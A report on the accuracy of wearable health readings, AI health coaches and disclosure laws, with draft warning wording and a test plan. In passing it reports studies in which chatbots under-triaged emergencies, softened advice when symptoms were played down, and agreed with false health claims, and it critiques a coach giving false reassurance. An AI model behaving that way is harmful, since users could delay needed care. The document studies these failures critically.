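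*A Smartwatch or Just a Watch?* (López-Ortiz, García-Chico and colleagues, 2025) compared a cheap watch, the KC08, with a blood pressure cuff, using 1,000 pairs of readings from 100 adults. The watch's systolic blood pressure readings were only 3.5 points too high on average, which is within the limit. But 95% of the differences lay between 28 points too low and 35 too high, which implies a standard deviation of about 16, and the watch's readings had practically no correlation with the cuff's (r = 0.04). They clustered around 112 whoever was wearing it. Repeated readings from one person varied by less than 2%, so someone who checked three times would find the watch very consistent. The Aura phone app had a similar fault. The study used one account for all participants, which could hamper software that adjusts to its user, and only five participants had an average systolic pressure of 140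 or more. The same watch measured resting heart rate well.

Devices sold as blood pressure monitors, rather than as wellness features, can also have large errors. *Validation of a popular consumer-grade cuffless blood pressure device* (Orini, 2025) tested one such device, a wristband from Aktiia. Thirty-one people wore it for 24 hours together with a medical cuff that inflated at set times. For 95% of systolic readings, the two devices differed by up to about 30 points in either direction. If Message B came from a device with similar errors, "134" could mean anything from 104, which is low-normal, to 164, which is clearly high. The wristband identified only about half of the people whose 24-hour average was above 130/80. The sample was small, and the test took place before the FDA cleared an Aktiia monitor for sale without a prescription.

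Reporting weekly or monthly averages, which a company might offer as a defence of its app, cancels out most random errors but helps less than one might expect. *Continual Versus Occasional Blood Pressure (COOL-BP) in Remote Hypertension Management* compared averages from a cuffless wrist monitor with averages from a home cuff, in 25 patients of a hypertension programme who had at least a week of readings from both. The cuffless systolic average was still 4.9 points higher than the cuff average, with a standard deviation of 11.3. Some errors are evidently specific to the person and remain however many readings the software collects.

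A constant error doesn't distort a trend, so a feature that only looks for changes could still work. However, the results on whether cuffless devices detect changes are not encouraging. Orini found that the Aktiia band understated both the normal fall in blood pressure at night and its variation in general. *Wearable, cuffless, and portable devices for blood pressure monitoring (2015–2025)* (Bustamante-Rodríguez, Ballena-Caicedo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a separate evaluation of Aktiia found it had trouble capturing changes caused by medication. Software that smooths out real changes is badly suited to a message like "above your usual range".

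Some studies report better results. *Reliability and Safety of Smartwatch Blood Pressure and Oxygen Saturation Measurements* reports good to excellent agreement between Samsung's Galaxy Watch 6 and a reference monitor in people aged 50 to 89, though only at rest and after calibration. *Validation of ring-type cuffless blood pressure (BP) monitoring device* reports that a ring called CART BP Pro tracked the difference between waking and sleeping pressure acceptably well, and that its results agreed moderately with those of a 24-hour cuff in identifying people whose pressure falls at night.

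Test conditions explain part of the disagreement. *Top Things to Know* (Cohen and Brady, 2025), a summary of an American Heart Association statement, notes that most tests take place in a quiet room immediately after calibration. Movement, posture, the sensor's position and its height relative to the heart can make later readings inaccurate. No international standard yet exists for cuffless devices that take occasional readings. Bustamante-Rodríguez and colleagues, who reviewed 63 sources, conclude that nobody should extrapolate results from one device, population or setting to another. They also distinguish cuffless devices from watches with a tiny inflatable cuff in the strap, which work much more like an ordinary monitor. *Cuffless Blood Pressure Monitoring Devices* (Caiani, 2026) presents a scientific statement that does not recommend using cuffless devices for clinical decisions.

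Buyers have to judge wellness features mostly by the maker's description. WHOOP's *Blood Pressure Insights* explains that the model uses "demographic factors" as well as sensor data, and that users took the comparison readings with a cuff shortly after waking. Demographic data can make an estimate look better than it is. A simple check would be to run the model without sensor data and see how much worse its estimates get. If they hardly get worse, the band is reporting what is normal for people of the user's age.

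### Sleep

Sleep tracking is a wellness feature in nearly every app, and independent researchers have tested it more thoroughly than most other wellness features. The reference standard is polysomnography, a night in a laboratory with electrodes on the head and face. Schyvens, Peters and colleagues (2025), in *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices*, had 62 adults wear two to four devices each during one such night. Only ten of the participants were women, and the group included both healthy people and people with suspected sleep apnoea.

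| Device | Typical error in total sleep | Share of waking time detected | Agreement on sleep stages (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch Series 8 | 28 min | 52% | 0.53 |
| Fitbit Charge 5 | 31 min | 48% | 0.41 |
| Fitbit Sense | 35 min | 49% | 0.42 |
| WHOOP 4.0 | 50 min | 40% | 0.37 |
| Garmin Vivosmart 4 | 54 min | 29% | 0.21 |
| Withings Scanwatch | 61 min | 31% | 0.22 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none beyond chance. All six devices recognized more than 90% of sleep, partly because they counted quiet wakefulness as sleep. They therefore tend to overestimate sleep most for people who lie awake for long periods, who are also the most likely to want an accurate figure.

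Estimates of sleep stages are much less reliable than estimates of total sleep. On average, the Apple Watch underestimated deep sleep by 25 minutes and the WHOOP band overestimated it by 31 minutes, when the participants had only a little over an hour of it. Someone wearing both could expect their readings for the same night to differ by almost an hour. An AI coach using data from one device might recommend changes to the user's evenings, while a coach using data from the other might say the user slept well.

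Rings show a similar pattern. *Smart Ring in Clinical Medicine*, a 2025 review, reports good results for the third-generation Oura ring in detecting sleep (about 94%) and decent results in detecting wakefulness (73% to 75%). But the ring put only about 53% of the night in the correct stage. These figures come from different sleepers than the wristband results, so they don't prove that rings are better at detecting wakefulness.

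### Stress and recovery

Stress has no universally accepted laboratory reference, so researchers usually ask people how stressed they feel and compare the answers with the device's score. *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, a study by Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues funded by the European Research Council, did this with 781 students in the Netherlands. The students wore a Garmin Vivosmart 4 for three months and answered up to 352 short surveys each. The watch's data matched their reports fairly well for sleep and less well for tiredness. For most students, the stress score had very little or no association with how stressed they said they were.

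*Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, a 2026 review, lists some smaller comparisons with stranger results. One study linked a higher Garmin stress score to moderate and intense good moods, but not to agitated bad ones. Another found that heart rate alone was more closely associated with reported stress than the score was.

The score may still describe bodily strain correctly, so these results don't show that the sensor is faulty. But "Your stress is high this afternoon" is a poor description of what the watch measured. Siepe and colleagues also excluded students with moderate or severe depression or several other mental health problems, so the results may not hold for the users such a message would affect most.

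Recovery scores have no true value to compare them with, but a company could at least check whether a low score predicts something that matters, such as slower running the next day, better than asking users how they feel. If it doesn't, little evidence supports the coach's advice to skip training.

### What an alert means, and what silence means

Apple's hypertension notification is a cleared medical device, so the figures for it are public. According to Apple's own study (Apple, 2025), 2,229 people with no diagnosis of hypertension joined, and 1,863 provided enough data. They wore the watch for 30 days and were asked to measure their blood pressure twice a day with a home cuff. Of the 585 who turned out to have hypertension, 241 received an alert, a sensitivity of 41.2%. Of the 1,278 without hypertension, 1,179 received no alert, a specificity of 92.3%.

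How likely a user is to have hypertension, given that the watch has or hasn't alerted them, depends on both these percentages and how common the condition is. Suppose 1,000 people use the feature and 300 of them have hypertension without knowing it. The watch alerts 41.2% of those 300, or about 124 people. It also wrongly alerts 7.7% of the other 700, or about 54.

| | Has hypertension | Does not | Total |
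|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 124 | 54 | 178 |
| No alert | 176 | 646 | 822 |

About 70% of the alerts are right (124 of 178). Of the 822 people who get no alert, 176 (about 21%) have hypertension, so getting no alert lowers a user's chance of having the condition only from 30% to 21%. MedTech Dive reports that researchers who applied Apple's figures to the US population got almost the same result: about 69% of alerts would be right, and about 79% of users without an alert would be free of hypertension.

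Those 176 people are falsely reassured if they take the absence of a notification to mean that they don't have hypertension. The FDA (2025) cleared the feature with the statement that the absence of a notification "does not indicate the absence of hypertension", and Apple reminds users of this during set-up. A wellness coach can undermine that warning by telling users who ask about their blood pressure that there is nothing to worry about. If it gave that answer to all 822 users who received no notification, it would be wrong for 176 of them.

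The low sensitivity was partly Apple's choice. Software like this gives each person a score, and the company decides how high the score must be before it sends an alert. Apple chose a threshold that keeps false alarms rare but misses more people. A lower threshold would produce more false alarms. With the rough figures Orini found for the Aktiia band, a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 80%, the same 1,000 users would receive 290 alerts, of which only 52% would be right. Of the 710 users who received no alert, 150 would still have hypertension, again about 21%.

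A company that sells a wellness feature makes the same choice, but doesn't have to publish the sensitivity, specificity or threshold. The FDA's policy requires "validated" values, and a company could meet that condition by reporting an average error, which isn't enough to fill in the table above. Users and their doctors therefore can't work out how much the absence of an alert should reassure them.

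Wearing the watch for longer may not help much. FDA documents show that in a two-year study, 86.4% of people without hypertension received no alert in any of six 30-day periods. If false alarms occurred at random in each period, only about 62% would have had none (0.923 to the sixth power). The errors must therefore fall largely on the same people. The same could be true of missed cases. If so, someone the watch misses in January will probably still have had no alert by June. The published summary doesn't report long-term sensitivity, which would settle this.

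### Who gets the worse readings

When a smartwatch gives no hypertension alert, people in groups where hypertension is common have less reason to be reassured than people in other groups. University of Utah's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability* (2026) gives the results by age and ethnicity. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute supported the analysis.

| Adults without a diagnosis | Chance of hypertension before using the feature | After an alert | After no alert |
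|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |
| Hispanic | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 36% | 75% | 26% |

For a 25-year-old user, an alert has a roughly even chance of being right, while a 65-year-old who gets no alert still has a one-in-three chance of having high blood pressure. These figures match what one gets by applying Apple's overall accuracy to every group, but accuracy differs between groups. After statistical adjustment, the feature was about 31% less sensitive in people under 60 than in older people, and about 33% less sensitive in people with a body mass index of 30 or below than in heavier people. Neither a doctor nor a friend would suspect high blood pressure in a slim 45-year-old, and the watch is also comparatively likely to miss it.

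Detection also depended on how severe the condition was. The feature caught 53.7% of people with stage 2 hypertension but only 29.6% of those with the milder stage 1. Apple reasonably stresses that the feature finds the more dangerous cases more often, though it still missed nearly half of them.

Apple reports no clinically meaningful difference by skin tone, but the estimate is imprecise. Sensitivity in people with lighter skin was 1.11 times that in people with the darkest two of six skin types, but the margin of error runs from 0.84 to 1.47, so the study can't rule out a considerable gap. People with the darkest skin types made up 15.1% of those enrolled but only 12.2% of those analyzed. If both figures are right, roughly a third of them were left out of the analysis, compared with about one in seven of the others. Apple does not explain why, and a weak optical signal is only one possibility.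 Its table also warrants some caution, because the percentages for women imply that more women were analyzed than enrolled.

Apple at least had to check whether its interpretations were right. The American Heart Association warns that the accuracy of cuffless devices may vary with skin tone, age, body shape and health condition. Kelshiker, Cheng and colleagues (2025) add in *Bridging the Regulatory Divide* that wellness users tend to be younger, wealthier and better educated than the general population. A company that tests its feature on existing customers will therefore learn less about how it performs for the people at highest risk of high blood pressure.

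### Testing what the language model writes

Google has funded and published some of the most detailed tests of language models on wearable data. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system with a three-part design similar to Google's commercial coach. Experts and users spent more than 1,100 hours producing over 7,000 ratings across ten tasks. In one task, the system had to turn a loosely worded question about someone's data into a sound analysis plan. It scored 75.6%, compared with 53.7% for the ordinary Gemini model it ran on.

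Two earlier Google projects are now mainly of historical interest. A 2024 system that wrote code to analyse a user's data correctly answered 84% of factual questions with numerical answers. A version of Gemini trained for sleep and fitness scored 79% on multiple-choice questions in sleep medicine, compared with 76% for a sample of human experts. That score is weak evidence of coaching ability, because users' questions, unlike exam questions, rarely contain all the facts needed to answer them.

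These tests assume the sensor data are correct, so an answer can get full marks for explaining a fall in deep sleep that never happened. The scores also depend on what graders consider a good answer. If a clinician rates "Your readings are normal for you" as clear and supportive, the test will reward false reassurance.

Most independent tests have covered general health chatbots. In January 2026 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the *Washington Post*, gave ChatGPT a decade of data from an Apple Watch and asked it to grade his heart health. It gave him an F, but his doctor disagreed. When Fowler repeated the question with the same data, the grade varied between F and B. Although this test used only one person's data, the varying grades show that the data alone didn't determine them.

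*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) used 60 cases written by clinicians and varied the circumstances to obtain 960 replies. ChatGPT Health recognized textbook emergencies such as stroke, but across all the emergencies it recommended too little urgency 52% of the time. In borderline cases, its advice shifted, usually towards less urgent care, when the description included a friend or relative playing down the symptoms. This is the closest published test of Message E, since users often play down their own symptoms in a similar way. The cases were difficult by design, so ordinary users would not encounter the 52% failure rate.

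Users can also introduce errors. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain a medical scenario and asked what might be wrong and where they should seek help. The language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People working with the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than people using whatever they normally would. Participants left out important details and did not always pick the right suggestion from the reply.

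Companies have since released much stronger models, so these percentages don't estimate how often a coach is wrong today. Better models will probably make fewer mistakes in arithmetic and medical knowledge. But they can't recover information that the sensor never collected, and they can't account for a symptom unless the user reports it, either unprompted or in answer to a question.

A coach could start from an accurate blood pressure reading, apply a genuine guideline and still name the wrong stage of hypertension, because the categories for clinic and home readings differ. A reading of 134/86 is stage 1 under the usual American categories for clinic measurements. Apple used the stricter categories for home readings, in which stage 1 covers only 130 to 134 systolic or 80 to 84 diastolic, so the same reading counts as stage 2.

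### What the messages do to people

False feedback can affect people even when their bodies have not changed. Draganich and Erdal (2014), in *Placebo Sleep Affects Cognitive Functioning*, pretended to measure students' sleep and randomly told them its quality was above or below average. Those told they had slept badly did worse on tests of attention and mental speed, however well they thought they had slept. Gavriloff and colleagues (2018) gave 63 people with insomnia wrist trackers and made up the results. Those given bad results reported lower mood and more daytime sleepiness than those given good ones.

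In *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets on Affect, Behavior, and Health*, Zahrt and colleagues (2023) gave 162 adults an Apple Watch and secretly reduced the step count shown to some of them. Compared with people who saw their true count, this group felt worse about themselves and ate less healthily, and their blood pressure and heart rate increased. All three experiments concern ordinary wellness figures with no mention of disease. Errors that regulators consider harmless, such as reporting too few steps or too little deep sleep, can therefore harm people, although the experiments were short and nobody knows how long the effects last.

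Evidence on anxiety comes mainly from heart patients using cleared functions. Rosman and colleagues (2024) surveyed 172 people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Those with wearables were more preoccupied with their symptoms than those without, and about one in five felt anxious when the device reported an irregular rhythm. Kelshiker and colleagues cite research on cardiology patients as evidence that wearables can cause psychological harm, but a survey can't establish this, because anxious patients may be more likely to buy a watch. *An Apple (Watch) a Day*, published by Viterbi Conversations in Ethics, describes an extreme case from 2020 in which rhythm notifications led a patient to make repeated, unnecessary visits to emergency rooms and clinics.

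Many people react much less. In the 2019 Apple Heart Study, which Apple funded and which followed about 419,000 people, 57% of those who received an irregular-rhythm notification and answered a later survey had contacted a health care provider outside the study. There is no comparable figure for the newer hypertension feature. Sensible Medicine's *How Good is the Apple Watch at Detecting Hypertension?* finds no information on whether participants in Apple's validation study knew about their notifications or sought care.

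False reassurance is the least studied harm. The University of Pennsylvania warns that the absence of an alert could lead to "false confidence", and the University of Utah warns that some people might skip a proper check with a cuff. Both warnings are plausible, but they are based on a calculation, not on following users. A direct study would be expensive because it would have to compare thousands of people with and without the feature over several years and count how many missed a diagnosis. Researchers can find the harm from false alarms much more easily, because unnecessary appointments show up in medical records, while delays in treatment leave no trace in the app.

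There is good evidence, however, that simple trackers get people moving. Ferguson and colleagues (2022) combined 39 earlier reviews covering about 164,000 people and found that trackers added roughly 1,800 steps a day. But trackers don't bring all the benefits that sellers associate with them. In a two-year trial with 471 young adults on a weight-loss programme, Jakicic and colleagues (2016) found that those who also received a wearable lost an average of 3.5 kg, compared with 5.9 kg for those without one.

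These trials tested step counts and goals, not generated interpretations. A useful test of the interpretations compares an app that has a language model with the same app without one. Jörke and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in a four-week trial of an exercise app called Bloom, with 54 people. Users of the AI version enjoyed their workouts more and believed more strongly that exercise was doing them good. Both groups became more active, with no significant difference between them. A trial this small could easily miss a modest benefit, but so far the evidence that written advice makes people more active is weaker than the evidence for step counts.

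### The five messages against the evidence

Message A uses the most reliable of these wellness figures, and its advice follows from the reading. However, "6 h 10 min" is more precise than the measurement allows, and "about six hours" would be better. Even the best wristband in the laboratory comparison could be wrong by more than 50 minutes on a single night, so the shortfall may not exist. The experiments with invented sleep results suggest that telling someone they slept badly can do some harm.

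Message B has the least support. A cuffless estimate can be off by 30 points, the software may smooth away the changes the message is meant to report, and resting is not a sensible response to one reading of 134/86. The most likely harms are needless worry for some users and a misleadingly mild number for those whose true pressure is much higher.

The advice in Message C is sound even if the readings are wrong, because a proper check will correct a false alarm, though the user will have had an unnecessary appointment and some anxiety. Its value depends on how many people with a problem never receive it. Apple's cleared notification misses 59% of them, and wellness makers don't have to disclose the figure for their own devices.

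None of these sensors can support the claim in Message D. Stage 1 hypertension spans only five points on home readings, a range far narrower than the errors in the Aktiia and KC08 tests. If the message is wrong, at least a doctor is likely to catch the error.

The readings behind Message E may be wrong, and its reassurance doesn't follow from them even if they are right. If 30% of users had hypertension, about one in five of those who got no alert would have it, even with a sensor as good as Apple's. Nobody has measured how many people stay at home after such a reply.

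## Writing a disclosure and testing whether it works

The cheapest remedy for an unreliable message is to print a warning beside it, though companies often put the warning in a footnote or on a help page, as Google and Oura do. Companies and lawmakers call all of these warnings disclosures, but some could be far more helpful than others to a person who has just received Message B or Message E.

### Five kinds of statement

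| Statement | Error it could prevent | Error it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote this | Thinking that a clinician wrote or checked the text | Believing a wrong answer |
| This is not a medical device | Thinking that a regulator checked the feature | Misjudging how far off a reading may be |
| This is how accurate it is | Treating an estimate as a cuff reading | Trusting a reading that happens to be one of the bad ones |
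| This is how sure the system is now | Acting on a weak signal or a shaky answer | Believing a confident mistake |
| This is when to seek care | Staying at home with a dangerous symptom | Needless worry and appointments |

Legislators mostly require the notice about AI. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires it, while the EU's wellness-app label includes none of the five. But knowing that software wrote Message E gives someone no particular reason to doubt it, especially if the same software has answered well before.

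Regulatory status is a poor guide to accuracy. Apple's cleared hypertension notification misses more than half of the people it is meant to identify, while an unregulated sleep tracker can measure total sleep fairly well.

How useful an accuracy figure is depends on which one the company picks. The KC08 watch's small average error would look excellent on a label, but single readings were often far off. Users of Message B need the range that covers nearly all readings. For Message E, an accuracy figure could do harm. The fault is in the message's conclusion, and stating how precisely the watch measures a pulse would make the reassurance more convincing.

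A statement of current certainty has to change from one message to the next. The company can often tell when a loose strap has spoiled the signal. Knowing how far to trust a language model's own estimate of its certainty is harder, but the company can test this by collecting all the answers the coach marked as 80% certain and counting how many were right. If only 60% were right, the 80% figure misleads people.

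Advice on when to seek care is the only one of the five that can protect users even if the sensor, the model and the company's accuracy figures are all wrong. It has to be specific, because "See a doctor if you are concerned" does little for someone the coach has just reassured.

### What four states require

All the laws in this table are in force, but none of them requires a wellness company to state how accurate its messages are.

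| Law | Who has to comply | Does it cover an ordinary wellness coach? |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | Health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices | No |
| California AB 489 | Anyone who develops or deploys the AI | Yes |
| Utah's general AI disclosure law | Sellers, with stricter rules for licensed occupations | Yes, but only when a user asks |
| Utah's mental health chatbot law | Suppliers of chatbots that appear to offer therapy or help with mental health conditions | Only if it appears to do so |
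| Texas HB 149 | Government agencies and health care providers | No |
| Texas SB 1188 | Health care practitioners | No |
| Illinois's therapy law | Anyone who offers therapy to the public | Only if it offers therapy |

California requires the most helpful notice, but not from consumer wellness companies. The California Legislature's *California § 1339.75* (2024), which codifies AB 3030, requires a clinic that sends patients AI-generated messages about their health to state that an AI wrote them and explain how to reach a human. In a chat, the notice must stay visible throughout. No notice is required if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. A clinic's chatbot would have to attach the notice to Message E, while a wristband company could send the same sentence without it.

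AB 489 does apply to wellness companies, but it bans certain terms and doesn't require any. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) prohibits any term in an AI product's advertising or functionality that implies a licensed human professional is giving the advice. Each use is a separate violation. A company should therefore not call its coach "Dr." or "your nurse", but Messages D and E as worded don't imply a licence, so they don't break this rule.

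The deadline for California's governor to sign this year's bills passed on 30 September, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). In *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, Reed Smith counts more than twenty new AI laws and expects three of them to significantly affect health care. A company should check those three before it finalizes the wording of its disclosure.

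Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires sellers that use generative AI to disclose it only when a consumer clearly asks. People in licensed occupations must disclose it beforehand if the conversation involves health data or medical advice. A seller can avoid penalties under these rules by identifying the AI at the start of the conversation and throughout. The state can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation.

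Another clause in the same Utah law may matter more when a message is wrong. A company accused of violating Utah's consumer protection statutes can't defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the statement. The legislature extended the original AI law only to July 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025), so it may lapse then.

Utah's separate law on mental health chatbots applies if a reasonable person would believe the chatbot can help manage or treat a mental health condition. Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) requires a notice that the chatbot is AI before first use, again when a user returns after a week away, and whenever a user asks. A coach that comments on stress might fall under this law if its maker advertises relief from anxiety.

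Texas's disclosure rule applies to health care services, which the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) defines as those that a licensed, registered or certified individual provides. This definition excludes a watch. The provider may give the notice through a hyperlink, which FTC staff consider inadequate for correcting a misleading advertisement. TMLT's *New AI disclosure requirements for physicians passed into Texas law* adds that, under SB 1188, practitioners who use AI in diagnosis must tell their patients and review the AI-generated records.

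The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* goes further than requiring disclosure. It prohibits anyone from offering or advertising therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Violations carry penalties of up to $10,000 each. The Act defines therapy to include services to "improve" someone's mental or behavioural health, which could describe many stress features. But it exempts public self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, so whether a feature is covered again depends largely on how the maker presents it.

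### Companion chatbots and the federal challenge

Twelve states have also passed laws on companion chatbots, which may affect wellness coaches sooner than the health laws do. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, report that the laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in effect and the other nine take effect in 2027. Most cover only humanlike chatbots that sustain a relationship with the user. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business uses and narrow functions. A coach that answers only questions about sleep may qualify for an exception, but that is harder to argue for WHOOP's coach because it invites users to have open-ended chats.

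All twelve laws require an AI notice and require the provider to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services. The referral requirement is a duty to state when to seek care, but it doesn't extend to headaches or chest pain. JD Supra's *New Year, New AI Rules* advises wellness platforms to pay close attention to California's version.

Tobey and colleagues add that Colorado's law restricts bots from posing as health care providers or dietitians. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) lists Colorado only among the states that ban posing as a mental health provider, and reports that no broader ban passed in 2026. A company with a nutrition coach should follow Tobey and colleagues' stricter reading. Older laws can also apply. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May under its Medical Practice Act after a chatbot allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist and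 gave a fake licence number.

Federal officials have tried to override state AI laws for a year, but Congress has passed no statute that does so. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the attempts up to late November:

- an executive order of 11 December 2025, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws
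- a White House framework of 20 March 2026, which asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard"
- the FTC's proposed policy statement of July 2026, under which federal law would displace conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

The task force joined a lawsuit against Colorado's earlier AI law, but the state replaced that law in May before any court ruled on the suit's arguments. The leading bill in Congress, H.R. 9925, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It would keep state rules for deployers, so most of the disclosure laws above would probably survive. Google both develops its model and deploys the coach, so it might argue that some rules burden it as a developer. One of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, now wants more protective state laws to survive as well. For now, companies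 have to comply with the state laws.

### What happens when people read them

Dietary supplements provide the longest test of a disclaimer about regulatory status. The mandatory American disclaimer states that the FDA has not evaluated the maker's claim and that the product is not for treating disease. In a 2002 Harris poll, 59% of adults still believed that a government agency had to approve supplements before sale. Dodge and Kaufman (2007) showed students labels with and without the disclaimer and found that it did not affect how safe or effective they thought the products were. Kesselheim and colleagues (2015) reviewed the research and concluded that the disclaimer does not reliably communicate what Congress intended. A line on a phone screen may be easier to notice than one on a bottle, but to understand "not a medical device", readers also have to know what regulators do with medical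 devices.

AI labels change people's attitudes, though not necessarily in a useful way. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) gave 2,280 people identical medical advice, telling each person that it came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor using AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when told an AI was involved, and were less willing to follow it. The effect can be small. When Cavalier and colleagues (2025) asked more than a thousand patients to rate replies to medical messages, disclosing that an AI had written a reply lowered satisfaction by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

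Neither result shows that people became better at spotting mistakes. Shekar and colleagues (2024) had 300 people judge medical answers from doctors and from a language model. Participants were often willing to follow even the model's low-accuracy answers, which they rated about as highly as the doctors'. If an AI label makes people trust every answer slightly less, it helps those who receive Message E but harms those who receive sound advice to see a doctor.

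Chatbots have almost stopped giving medical disclaimers of their own. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models from five companies on 500 common patient questions, asking each question three times. A response counted as having a disclaimer only if it included a statement that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

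| Year of the models | Replies with a medical disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The starting figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the first step of the decline is uncertain. Sharma and colleagues also tested the models through the developer interface, and a consumer app may add its own warnings. Still, a company that relies on a supplier's model for disclaimers can lose nearly all of them in one update. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2% of replies in 2024, but its successor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did so in only 2.1%. Questions about test results are the most similar to those people ask about wearable data, and across all years only 5.2% of replies to them had a disclaimer.

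Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical reply, adapted to the seriousness of the question. Adapting the disclaimer matters more than how often it appears. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions* (2023), an older test, examined 100 replies per model that agreed with a false health claim. Between 25% and 32% of those from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Bing Copilot also advised consulting a professional, but this advice did not correct the false claim. Sharma and colleagues would not have counted it as a disclaimer, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable.

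Telling users that an answer is uncertain has better results. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer medical questions and gave some of the participants help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

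In five experiments with 5,780 people, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found little sign that admitting uncertainty destroys trust, as companies may fear. Giving a numerical range beside a figure lowered trust only slightly, while vague verbal statements of uncertainty lowered it more. This favours using a range in Message B rather than the word "estimated".

Warnings can also make people too cautious. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people work on logic and estimation problems with a language model's help and tested several interventions, including a disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain passages. People relied less on wrong answers, but mostly did not get better at deciding when to rely on the model. Uncertainty statements help only if they appear more often where the coach is wrong more often.

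### Do disclosures mainly protect the seller?

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandatory disclosure usually fails because people don't read it, don't understand it or can't use it, and that lawmakers like it because it requires little from them. A disclaimer on a wearable also gives the company something to show a judge, and it may change how the company behaves. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), advisers who had to disclose a conflict of interest gave more biased advice than those who did not, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough. Similarly, a product team that has added "not medical advice" may feel less need to fix Message E.

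This objection applies to most disclaimers now in use, but not to disclosures that contain facts people can act on. Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch (2009) replaced the small print in advertisements for two heartburn drugs with a simple table of benefits and side effects. In a trial with 231 adults, 68% of those who saw the table chose the better drug, compared with 31% of those who saw the ordinary text, an effect few safety messages match.

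An accuracy figure can also help people who never read it, because the company has to run a test to get the figure and then publish it. Shangguan and colleagues (2019), for example, combined studies of food labelling and found that it was associated with a 64% cut in the artificial trans fat in products, although lawsuits and bans also pushed companies to remove it. A wearable company that had to print "may be 30 points off" would have a strong reason to improve the estimate or drop it. The label "An AI wrote this" doesn't give companies that reason, since they can print it without testing anything.

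Lawmakers can also remove the protection. Utah's clause on AI statements partly does this, and FTC staff already treat a disclaimer as ineffective if people are still misled.

### Draft wording for Messages B and E

For Message B, a specific disclosure could read: "This is an estimate from your pulse. A cuff could read 30 points higher or lower. Don't change any medication because of this estimate. Use a cuff to find out your blood pressure." The 30-point figure comes from the independent test of the Aktiia band, and each company would have to insert its own figure.

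With an error that large, many users will reasonably wonder why the app shows a number at all. If an honest disclosure makes the message look pointless, the company should rewrite the message, for example: "Your blood pressure estimate was higher than usual this morning. Single estimates can be far off, so check with a cuff." This version also drops the bad advice to take it easy.

For Message E, the disclosure has to contradict the message: "This coach can't tell what is causing a headache, and normal readings don't rule anything out. Get emergency help if a headache is sudden and severe, or comes with confusion, weakness, or trouble speaking or seeing. If headaches keep coming back, see a health professional." Clinicians should approve the list of warning signs. It would be better to delete the reassurance and send only the disclosure.

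The FDA's wellness policy disqualifies products whose prompts recommend a specific clinical action, and a strict reader might apply this to "Get emergency help". The company can reasonably answer that the advice depends on the symptom, not the sensor, and would be the same for someone without a watch. Removing the emergency line to protect the product's wellness status would be a mistake.

The symptom disclosure should be fixed text that appears whenever a user mentions a symptom, because a language model generating it may leave it out or soften it. The filter that detects these mentions will miss some, so the company has to test it as well. Both disclosures should appear directly under the claim they correct, on the same screen and in the same type size.

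The other messages need less drafting. Rounding Message A to "about six hours" is enough. No disclosure can fix Message D, because putting "this is not a diagnosis" beside a diagnosis only confuses people. The people who most need a disclosure about Message C never receive the message, so the company should state during set-up and in each monthly report that not getting a notice doesn't mean the readings are healthy.

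### Testing the versions

A company can compare four versions of each message: the message alone, the message with a standard line such as "For general wellness only", the message with the specific disclosure, and the rewritten message.

1. Recruit people like the product's users, with extra participants from groups where a mistake would matter most, such as older people and those who find health information hard to follow.
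2. Give everyone a short story and a realistic phone screen. For Message E, half the stories should include a warning sign and half should describe a mild headache that needs no care. Nobody should test false reassurance on people with real headaches.
3. Assign each participant to one version at random.
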